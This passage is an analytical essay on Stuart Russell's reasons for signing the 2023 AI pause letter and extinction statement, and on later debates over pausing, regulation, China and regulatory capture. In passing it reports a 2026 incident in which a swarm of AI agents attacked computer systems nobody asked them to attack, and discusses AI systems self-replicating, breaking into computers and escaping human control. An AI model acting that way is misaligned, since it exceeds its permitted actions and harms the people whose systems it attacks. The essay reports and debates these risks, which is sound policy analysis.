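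An opponent could also use the calculation to argue for hurrying. Russell valued the benefits of AGI at about 14 quadrillion dollars, assuming it would give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. The best reply is that caution would delay those benefits, whereas extinction would prevent them permanently. But a fair calculation would also include the people harmed by the delay.

In the 2025 deposition, Russell said it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk and he did not know how the economist Daron Acemoglu had arrived at an estimate of 25%. He proposed instead that the risk should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and he thought the human race would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year.

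This makes his case much less sensitive to the risk estimate. A hypothetical 1% risk over 30 years is about one in 3,000 per year, more than 30,000 times his limit. Someone could think that figure a thousand times too high and still find the risk unacceptable. But his case now depends on the limit, which is extremely strict. With 8 billion people alive, one in 100 million per year comes to 80 expected deaths a year, while Russell himself says car crashes kill 1.35 million. He must therefore think either that extinction is far worse than the sum of the deaths, or that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on everybody else. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level was probably "zero", which no technology could meet.

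### Why his doubts about LLMs did not stop him

When Russell signed, he did not believe that LLMs were about to become AGI. He told the senators that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce it, and that developers were reportedly running out of good text to train on. He gave the example of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. Physicists had built it on centuries of accumulated work, and he said nobody had any idea how an LLM could do anything similar.

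He also listed specific weaknesses of LLMs. An LLM had no memory beyond the text in front of it. It could not think for longer about a harder question, because the input passed through a fixed number of layers before it produced an answer. It had trouble with complex plans and still got long additions wrong. Russell thought AGI needed several conceptual breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, cumulative learning and discovery, and the ability to plan and manage activity over long periods.

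Russell's doubts were compatible with signing the extinction statement, which is about AI in general and gives no date. He doubted that one method would be enough on its own, but he knew that many research groups were trying to supply what it lacked. He cited Auto-GPT, which turned GPT-4 into a program that could carry out several steps without waiting for a person, and Google's plan to combine LLMs with reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis had told an interviewer that Google DeepMind knew what was missing and was working hard on it. By one investor's count, eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023, roughly ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation over the same period. Every AI researcher Russell had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was much closer than they had thought.

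He could therefore believe, without contradiction, that LLMs weren't enough, that the missing breakthroughs might come at any time, and that nobody was ready to control the resulting AI. His doubts about LLMs do weaken the case for urgency, since several breakthroughs might take decades. But solving the control problem might take decades too, and he worried that the breakthroughs might come first.

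Three years later, much of his list is out of date.

| Missing in 2023, according to Russell | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory beyond the text in front of the model | Many products save notes and retrieve them later, though a conversation does not usually change the network itself |
| Thinking at length before answering | Standard in reasoning models |
| Planning and managing long activities | AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
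| Reliable addition of long numbers | Routine, with written working or a short program |
| A consistent internal model of the world | Still disputed; many models invent fewer facts, but they still invent some |
| Cumulative learning and discovery | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but has not carried out a project like LIGO |

Russell's narrower claim has held up fairly well. Besides training larger networks on more text, developers closed these gaps by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, letting models work longer on each question, and giving them tools.

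His later forecasts look worse. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he was still sceptical that LLMs would lead to AGI and said, "We may have reached pretty much the plateau". A month later he told Handelsblatt that reasoning models were closer to AGI but probably still not enough. He put the chance that the necessary breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble burst at about 25%, which he described as a gut feeling. AI then advanced rapidly during 2026, above all in mathematics.

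That mistake doesn't weaken his reasons for signing. If the abilities he thought were missing have arrived faster than he expected, there is less time to solve the control problem. The main evidence against his position is that AI has become far more capable since 2023 and people have not lost control of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but Russell's argument was always about systems that surpass people in every relevant respect, so experience with weaker systems can't settle it.

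### Russian roulette

Russell's language became harsher. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that governments were allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

A revolver with one bullet in six chambers would give a 17% chance of death, which is within the range of estimates Russell had been quoting from other people, but nothing suggests that he meant it as a numerical estimate. He had told Handelsblatt that AI companies' own estimates were between 10% and 50%, and that Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, had guessed between 5% and 50%. Russell's own 25% was his estimate of the chance of breakthroughs towards AGI, not of extinction.

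In New Delhi he described the danger as AI systems taking control, with "human civilization being collateral damage in that process". This is still the King Midas argument, since collateral damage is harm nobody intended. Reporters put it more strongly, writing of human extinction, which is a different outcome from the end of civilisation. AFP wrote of a race that risked wiping out humanity, and Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, wrote that Russell believed unregulated innovation could lead to extinction. His testimony makes clear that he does believe this.

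Since 2023 he had also shifted more of the responsibility to governments. He told AFP he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to disarm, but that their investors would fire any who did so alone. Some had said so publicly and others had told him privately. In the testimony he had urged governments to use a window of opportunity to assert control over AI. *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he was saying humanity was losing control of it.

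### What the sentence commits a signer to

A person who signs the extinction statement roughly accepts that AI poses some real risk of human extinction, that people can reduce that risk, and that doing so deserves worldwide attention, as pandemics and nuclear war do.

The word "alongside" in the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but leaves the size of the risks open. A signer could think that nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions, and that AI belongs on the list because so few people are working on it. Some descriptions of the statement went further. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the *New York Times*, reported that the signatories considered AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

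Signers can also disagree about how extinction would happen. Some may fear a machine that nobody can switch off, and others a person who uses AI to make a plague. Russell worried about both. He told the senators about an exercise at MIT in which, within an hour, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students and explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA. The exercise did not test whether the students could have made one. He also told CNN that even a perfectly safe design for AGI would not stop "Dr. Evil" from building a different one.

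Signing the statement also does not mean putting extinction ahead of the harms that AI already causes. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, said on the day of publication that societies can manage several risks at once, and described the choice as "yes/and" instead of "either/or", according to a CNN (2023) wire report. Russell's testimony was consistent with this view. He discussed bias, manipulation, disinformation and lost jobs at length before extinction, and most of the rules he proposed would apply to systems already on the market.

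Russell's position on AGI goes well beyond the sentence he signed and differs from that of his co-signer Sam Altman. Lawyers for Altman's company, OpenAI, later called Russell a "doomer" in the Musk case and tried to keep his testimony out of court, as The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* reported.

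## Whether a pause could have worked

Critics began calling the pause letter impractical the day it was made public. Most thought it asked for too much, though a few thought it asked for far too little. Russell answered many of them, but never all in one place.

### Who would make the companies stop

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, wrote on 29 March 2023 that the six-month moratorium was a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could realistically stop every team from building larger LLMs, and that they should not step in. In his view, for governments to pause an emerging technology that officials did not understand would harm competition, set a bad precedent and be "awful innovation policy". He also argued that a pause would delay better models, which would improve the useful new applications he was seeing in education, health care and food.

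On 7 April Ng discussed the letter in an online broadcast with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research and development, which he thought would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. He also thought it was too early to discuss safety measures for human-level AI because nobody had a design for it, and compared this to fitting seat belts to a car that doesn't exist.

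Russell had never expected a company to stop voluntarily, so he agreed with Ng on that point. They disagreed about whether governments should force companies to stop.

Russell replied that governments restrain technologies all the time. In his Senate testimony he gave nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as examples. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches were subject to far more regulations than AI systems. An American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet about 50,000 new ones open every year. He told the World Economic Forum that technology companies had spent decades teaching governments to repeat that regulation kills innovation, until governments were afraid to pass a law. He said people get on aeroplanes because they trust them, and that this trust exists because the industry has to follow strict rules.

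That is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation and innovation can't coexist, but a weaker argument for Russell's own rule. He told the senators that in all four industries the provider must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. This is true of reactors, aircraft and medicines, but a café doesn't have to prove anything about a particular sandwich. Inspectors visit the kitchen and can close it if it is dirty. So a person could accept that AI needs regulation and still prefer inspections to proof of safety before sale. The choice depends mostly on how bad the worst failure could be.

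LeCun's distinction between products and research is harder to answer, because most of Russell's examples concern products. Medicines and nuclear power support Russell's case better. A drug company needs permission before it first gives a new compound to people, and nobody may build even a small research reactor without a licence, so governments do regulate research when the experiment itself could hurt someone. LeCun evidently thought training an LLM was harmless in this sense. He was probably right about the models of early 2023, and Russell himself was not too concerned about GPT-4 going rogue.

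### What "more powerful than GPT-4" means

Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. At an MIT event in April 2023, he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 but was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. He was right about this gap, because a company could comply with the letter and still connect GPT-4 to the web, let it run programs, or put it in a loop that carried out long tasks. At about that time, OpenAI was introducing plug-ins that linked ChatGPT to outside services, and Russell cited Auto-GPT as a reason not to be complacent. Russell's condition on release would have covered such additions better than a halt to training.

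Critics also doubted that anyone could measure the threshold. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, which an auditor can count. But nobody outside OpenAI could have applied it in March 2023, because OpenAI had left GPT-4's computation out of its technical report. The European Union later wrote such a rule into its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

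A fixed ceiling goes out of date, though. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same computation would achieve as much after a six-month pause as about 1.7 times as much computation (2^(6/8)) would have at the start. After three years the factor would be about 23 (2^(36/8)). A ceiling at GPT-4's level would have worked tolerably well for a six-month pause, but badly for a long ban unless somebody kept lowering it.

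A short pause would have been easier to enforce than to define. Training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the Future of Life Institute had conceded that very few developers could do it. In 2023, nearly all of these developers were American companies or belonged to one, so the US government could probably have enforced a six-month pause if it had wanted to.

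Russell conceded to senators that researchers did not know how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that present an existential risk, or how to identify the precursor systems whose further development might lead to one. He still thought it clear that continuing towards AGI with the level of safety at the time was likely to lead to unacceptable risk.

Those two positions are consistent. A doctor can be sure that a bottle of whisky a day will ruin a patient's liver without knowing which glass will do it. But the doctor then has to set a cautious limit, and a similar limit on AI would stop some harmless systems. The concession also makes Russell's demand that companies not develop AGI until they can control it hard to enforce, because a regulator would not know which projects to stop.

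### What happens when the pause ends

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in an online debate in September 2023 that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended. Chip factories would keep working during the pause, and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Companies could then use all the new chips and methods at once, which would give people less time to learn from each step.

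The size of the jump after a pause depends on how long the pause lasts. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, it would double in six months and increase about 1,000-fold (4⁵) in five years. A doubling would have been small next to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times as much computation by Epoch's estimates. The objection is therefore weak against the six-month pause the letter proposed. It is strong against a long ban, although companies would presumably buy fewer chips if they could not use them.

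Russell's rule is a partial answer, because a jump matters less if the new system has already passed a safety test. The jump would matter a great deal if a government abandoned the rule early, for instance in a war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, had the opposite complaint. He did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He thought the important issue was what would happen once AI became smarter than people, and he warned that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present state, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

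He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods improved, so that it didn't become outdated. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. This plan is more coherent than the letter's because it has a measurable limit and a means of enforcing it. But no major government was close to adopting it in 2023, and bombing another country's data centre could start a war.

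Yudkowsky was right that researchers could not solve the control problem in six months. Russell's own position implied the same, since he believed that they would have to rebuild AI on a different foundation. His own rule had no end date, so the criticism applies more to the letter than to him.

### The argument about China

Many people objected that Chinese companies would continue while American ones paused. Three years later, Anthropic's chief executive still made a version of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

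Russell was impatient with the objection about China. He told the World Economic Forum that people said "but China" as if it won every argument, and that the reasoning was not logical. He also said China had already proposed rules "much stricter than anything the United States is likely to produce". China's internet regulator had published draft rules on 11 April 2023 that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. No LLM can guarantee that, and Russell said many people therefore saw the draft as a de facto ban.

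But the final rules, which took effect on 15 August, asked providers only for effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public. On 31 August the Chinese company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone. Even the draft mainly governed public services, so a Chinese laboratory could have kept training larger models in private. Russell's evidence showed that the Chinese government was willing to restrain its companies, but not that China would join a pause.

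Whether the "but China" objection to a pause is logical depends on how likely the winner of the race is to lose control of what it builds. As an invented example, suppose that a country gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 10 if its rival wins, and that both countries lose 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose also that the two are evenly matched and that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever races.

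| What one country does | Expected value if the risk is 1% | Expected value if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and the other pauses too | 0 | 0 |
| Races while the other pauses | 8.9 | −12 |
| Races, and the other races too | −1 | −20 |
| Pauses while the other races | −10.9 | −28 |

At a risk of 1%, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the China argument is sound. At 20%, neither country wants to race if the other has stopped, though each would rather race than be the only one to pause. Above about 9%, both countries would keep to a pause if each could check that the other was doing the same. The dispute about China is therefore partly about the size of the risk and partly about inspection. The signatories asked for a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it in China.

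In 2023, the United States could probably have waited six months without losing its lead over China. No Chinese company had shown a model as good as GPT-4, and the United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Russell does not seem to have used this simpler reply to concerns about China.

### What the biologists did

Russell's favourite example of successful restraint was genetic engineering. He told the World Economic Forum that biologists in the 1970s had strictly limited experiments on disease organisms, and that what became a total ban on inheritable changes to the human genome had "pretty much held up". The Future of Life Institute also cited such changes in a footnote to the pause letter, along with human cloning, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

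The early history of gene splicing matches the letter's proposal more closely than Russell's summary suggests. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to hold off from certain gene-splicing experiments. The scientists held off until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions suited to the risk of each kind of experiment, and research then resumed. This voluntary pause of about seven months, in which experts wrote safety protocols, was almost exactly what the letter asked for.

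But a pause was easier for the biologists. They could name the experiments that worried them. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the rules by withholding money, and few companies were waiting to sell a product. In 2023 AI laboratories had billions of dollars of private investment and were competing for customers. Commercial interests were so strong by then that, in Berg's own view, the time for an Asilomar had probably passed. The precedent shows that scientists can pause, but it gives little reason to think AI companies would have done so without a law.

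Russell also conflated Asilomar with the later bans on genetically engineering people. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left that subject off the agenda, and the bans came from legislators and funding bodies. The bans have mostly held. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### The rules he proposed to the Senate

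By July 2023 Russell had moved on from the pause. Because nobody could define a dangerous system in advance, Russell proposed rules that depended mostly on what a system does:

- The government would license AI providers and keep a register of hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs.
- A provider would have to withdraw a system immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological or chemical weapons, or defamed real people. Fines might follow.
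- Every provider would need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate.
- A new federal agency would write detailed rules, and an international body would coordinate them between countries.

A regulator can apply rules like these without measuring how powerful a system is. Russell called them necessary but not sufficient for safety. He expected them to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable, because a company can't promise that its product will never do these things unless it can predict the product's behavior.

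Some of the rules are stricter than they look. LLMs in 2023 sometimes invented accusations against real people, with made-up references. If one such accusation were enough to force a chatbot off the market, hardly any would have remained. If companies could not meet the criteria, Russell's view was "so be it". The shutdown rule would also have been very hard for developers of open models to meet. A week before the hearing, Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and the company had no way to switch off the copies on other people's computers.

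Withdrawing a system from sale also happens only after it has done harm, which works well enough for a chatbot that libels someone but poorly for a program that has already copied itself elsewhere. Russell's more ambitious answer was to change the hardware. Existing computers run any program that hasn't been identified as malicious, and he wanted machines that run only programs shown to be safe. At first a chip might just check for an authorised producer's digital signature, as web browsers already do. Eventually each program would carry a mathematical proof of its own safety, which the chip could check quickly. He thought this might be enforceable because very few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars.

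The signature check is practical, at least for new chips. Russell's earlier concession is a problem for the proof, because nobody can prove that a program is safe without first defining "safe". Such proofs could rule out particular kinds of misbehaviour, but not yet the loss of control that worried him most.

The agency is the best of these ideas because it could update its rules without a new law each time. Russell pointed out that the European Union had to add a whole new section on LLMs to its AI Act because legislators had not considered them when drafting began. None of these ideas required companies to stop training, but a government that wanted to impose a pause later would need the register first, since it cannot halt training runs it does not know about.

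### From March to September 2023

When the World Economic Forum interviewer remarked that there had been no pause, Russell said that this was "up for debate". He pointed to the Chinese draft, US Senate leader Chuck Schumer's promise of very strict regulation, and Altman's announcement that OpenAI "will not be training GPT-5".

Schumer held the first of a series of private forums on AI in September 2023 and published a policy roadmap the following May. Neither the forums nor the roadmap led to a strict federal law.

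Altman had said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". In May he told a Senate subcommittee that the company had no plans to start within the next six months. He seems to have kept to that. In November he told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, and the company released it on 7 August 2025. So Russell's remark was true for the period of the proposed pause, but he left out the time limit, which made it sound as if OpenAI had given up on GPT-5 rather than delayed it. Altman was also correcting a false claim in an early version of the letter that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, so his statement was not much of a concession.

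Other companies kept developing AI models. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest version, which Google announced in December, took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4. If that is right, Google spent part of the proposed six-month pause training the kind of system the letter had asked labs not to train. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

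Governments did not impose a moratorium. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including outside testing before release. Four days later Russell complained to the Senate that the companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour and then promised only to "give significant attention" to them. He had already told the World Economic Forum that a voluntary code was no good for something like unlicensed medical advice, where someone could make money by breaking the code.

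The letter completely failed to halt training. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded in 2025 that it had made no difference to the industry's pace. This outcome fits Russell's prediction that no company would stop unless a government forced it to, but it does not prove Ng's stronger claim that a government would have been wrong to try.

### The prohibition of 2025

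The superintelligence statement that Russell signed in October 2025 avoided some of the letter's problems. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is strong public support. It sets no six-month limit and does not mention a particular model. More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed at launch, but the heads of the leading AI companies had not. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter had.

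The signatories addressed Yudkowsky's complaint about length by making the ban conditional. They also partly addressed the worry about a sudden jump, because the ban would end only when researchers agreed that it was safe to continue. But they did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how many dissenters would prevent one. A regulator would also still face the problem Russell had described to the Senate, of recognising a project heading for superintelligence before it got there.

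Russell's comment that this was not a ban "in the usual sense" is only half right. The first condition is a safety requirement of the kind he had wanted since 2023. The second would keep the prohibition in place if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if everybody agreed that it was safe. There are good democratic reasons for such a rule, but it requires more than the "adequate safety measures" that Russell described. Until both conditions were met, the prohibition would affect a company trying to build superintelligence in the same way as an ordinary ban.

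### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

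In 2023, Russell wanted AI systems to be withdrawn immediately if they showed certain behaviours, including breaking into other computer systems. But his condition on release doesn't cover AI that companies use internally to build more AI. The pause letter's halt to training would have dealt with that more directly.

Amodei nevertheless wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

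This is a serious objection to pausing for technical research, but a much weaker one to Russell's other reason, which was to give the law time to catch up. Nobody needs a dangerous model to set up an agency or register training runs. Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) had complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in that time. He added that it had been hard to design the right policies before AI's radical effects appeared. Even so, Congress's slowness is a reason to have started in 2023.

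Amodei's plan had three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with countries such as China. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Their response fits what Russell had said in February, that the heads of the main companies wanted to disarm but could not do it alone. Staff at the laboratories had published their own open letter in July.

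Others opposed any slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which cited the *Guardian*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. China's response is a worse sign for a joint pause than anything Russell faced in 2023.

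David Krueger, who had the idea for the extinction statement, thought the plan was too timid and called for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether anyone should let the industry police itself.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that did roughly that. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, the accord has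 the weakness Russell saw in voluntary codes in 2023.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed legislation that included a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic immediately adopted a small version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

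The 14-day wait is a timed pause about one-thirteenth as long as the one Russell signed up to. It limits one use of a finished model but doesn't stop anyone from training or selling it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had also signed the 2023 letter, was scathing about the wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

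The China argument has changed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that America had enough of a lead, and enough other ways to hold China back, to take reasonable precautions. But these advantages allow only a short delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

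## Whether the warnings served the people who signed them

While some critics called the pause unworkable, others asked who stood to gain from it. They accused the signatories of four different things:

- Frightening warnings advertise the product.
- They invite rules that only large firms can afford to follow.
- A pause would hold back the leading company while its rivals caught up.
- Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

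Each of these accusations assumes a different interest, though people often treat them as the same. The signatories' interests also differed. In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman ran the company with the leading product, Elon Musk was preparing to compete with it, and Russell was a professor with a research centre to fund.

### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the pause letter on the day it was made public. According to Fortune (2023), she thought it fed the hype around AI while claiming to point out the dangers. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's boasts and so helps spread them. Their example was the claim that AI was becoming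 "human-competitive at general tasks", for which the signatories cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is in the real world.

The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* later made a similar complaint about talk of extinction. It argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete over AI, which encourages investment in technology firms.

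Companies don't usually sell a product by telling customers it might kill them, but investors may react differently, because a technology that might take over the world sounds as if it could also make a lot of money. It is hard to establish whether the warnings attracted investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. The dates fit that explanation, since Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

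Altman had also talked this way before he had an AI product to sell. In 2015, before OpenAI was founded that December, he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", a remark The Decoder quoted during the Musk lawsuit. So he didn't invent the fear to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later. The charge fits Musk badly, because the pause letter made a competitor's product look impressive.

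Russell had no product to advertise either, but his remarks sometimes helped advertise OpenAI's. He told the World Economic Forum that developers had in effect added "hundreds of millions or billions of human-sized intellects" to the world within a week or two. He also marvelled at a version of Cinderella in 26 words, each beginning with the next letter of the alphabet. But in the same interview he complained that LLMs made things up. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he used the phrase "word salad" for student essays he suspected AI had written, and said the evidence for AI's usefulness was mixed even in routine programming.

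No direct reply from Russell to the advertising charge has turned up. Part of the charge was Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that the signatories were exaggerating what AI could do. That objection is weaker now because AI has come much closer to the letter's description.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Safety rules can give large firms such an advantage because much of the cost of complying is the same for firms of any size. Suppose it costs $20 million to show that a model is safe. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that brings in $50 million. A developer that gives its model away might have no revenue to pay with.

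Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made this accusation most bluntly in October 2023. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, and said that scientists who voiced such fears were helping lobbyists. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because his employer, Meta, was giving its models away.

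Kapoor and Narayanan had already warned of a similar problem that could arise without any new law. They wrote that fear of propaganda gave companies a perfect excuse to keep their models closed, and OpenAI had used that excuse when it disclosed so little about GPT-4. They expected the letter's hype to make companies lock down their models even more, making it harder for outsiders to find security flaws.

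*Nature*'s editors had the opposite fear from Ng and LeCun, that talk of extinction would weaken the case for regulating the industry. A company might want both outcomes, with strict rules for future systems and small competitors and lax ones for the products it already sells. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 somewhat fit this pattern. In May, Altman suggested to US senators that a new agency license the most capable models. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act.

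Since then the companies have more often tried to weaken rules than to invite them. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before developers release a model. On 2 June 2026 a presidential order asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety tests before release. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. Weakening rules this way may also be regulatory capture, but warning about extinction is an odd way to seek weaker rules.

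The suspicion has survived, partly because a company can restrict competitors through its own safety measures. In June 2026, Anthropic's safeguards on its Fable 5 model gave a weaker model to some users whose requests looked like distillation (using one model's output to train another), without telling them. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that AI researchers called this an attempt to hamstring open-source research and centralise power in private firms. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. When the company called for a slowdown that September, Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take the warning seriously but not treat it as "cover for entrenching US labs".

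Russell doesn't run an AI company, but some of his proposals could have protected companies that other people run. For instance, the shutdown rule in his Senate plan would have been far easier for large companies that keep their models on their own computers to follow than for developers of open models.

Russell also supported rules aimed at the biggest developers. In August 2024 he publicly backed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk supported it too, which counts in his favour here because it would probably have covered his own company.

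Most of Russell's replies about regulation address people who think it is bad for the industry, rather than Ng and LeCun's complaint that it would benefit the largest firms too much. He told the World Economic Forum that without regulation many familiar technologies "wouldn't exist", and he used Chernobyl to argue that rules would save his field from being destroyed.

Russell came closer to answering them when he said that technology companies had been using their power to *prevent* regulation. He compared them with the oil industry, saying that eight of the world's ten biggest companies had been oil companies 20 years earlier and eight were now technology companies. The oil figure is wrong if he meant market value. Microsoft, General Electric, Walmart and Pfizer were all near the top in 2003, and only about three of the ten were oil companies. His main point still fits most of the lobbying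 since 2023.

### Musk's new company

The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis raised the third charge on 30 March 2023 in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, published on spinellis.gr. He wrote that the letter's threshold "photographs OpenAI's offering". GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so OpenAI would have to stop while other companies improved theirs. Many of the letter's signatories worked for such companies.

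Musk is the obvious example. According to press reports of a Nevada company filing, he created his AI company, xAI, on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the 2026 trial, reports that he signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the filing date suggests that the company already existed.

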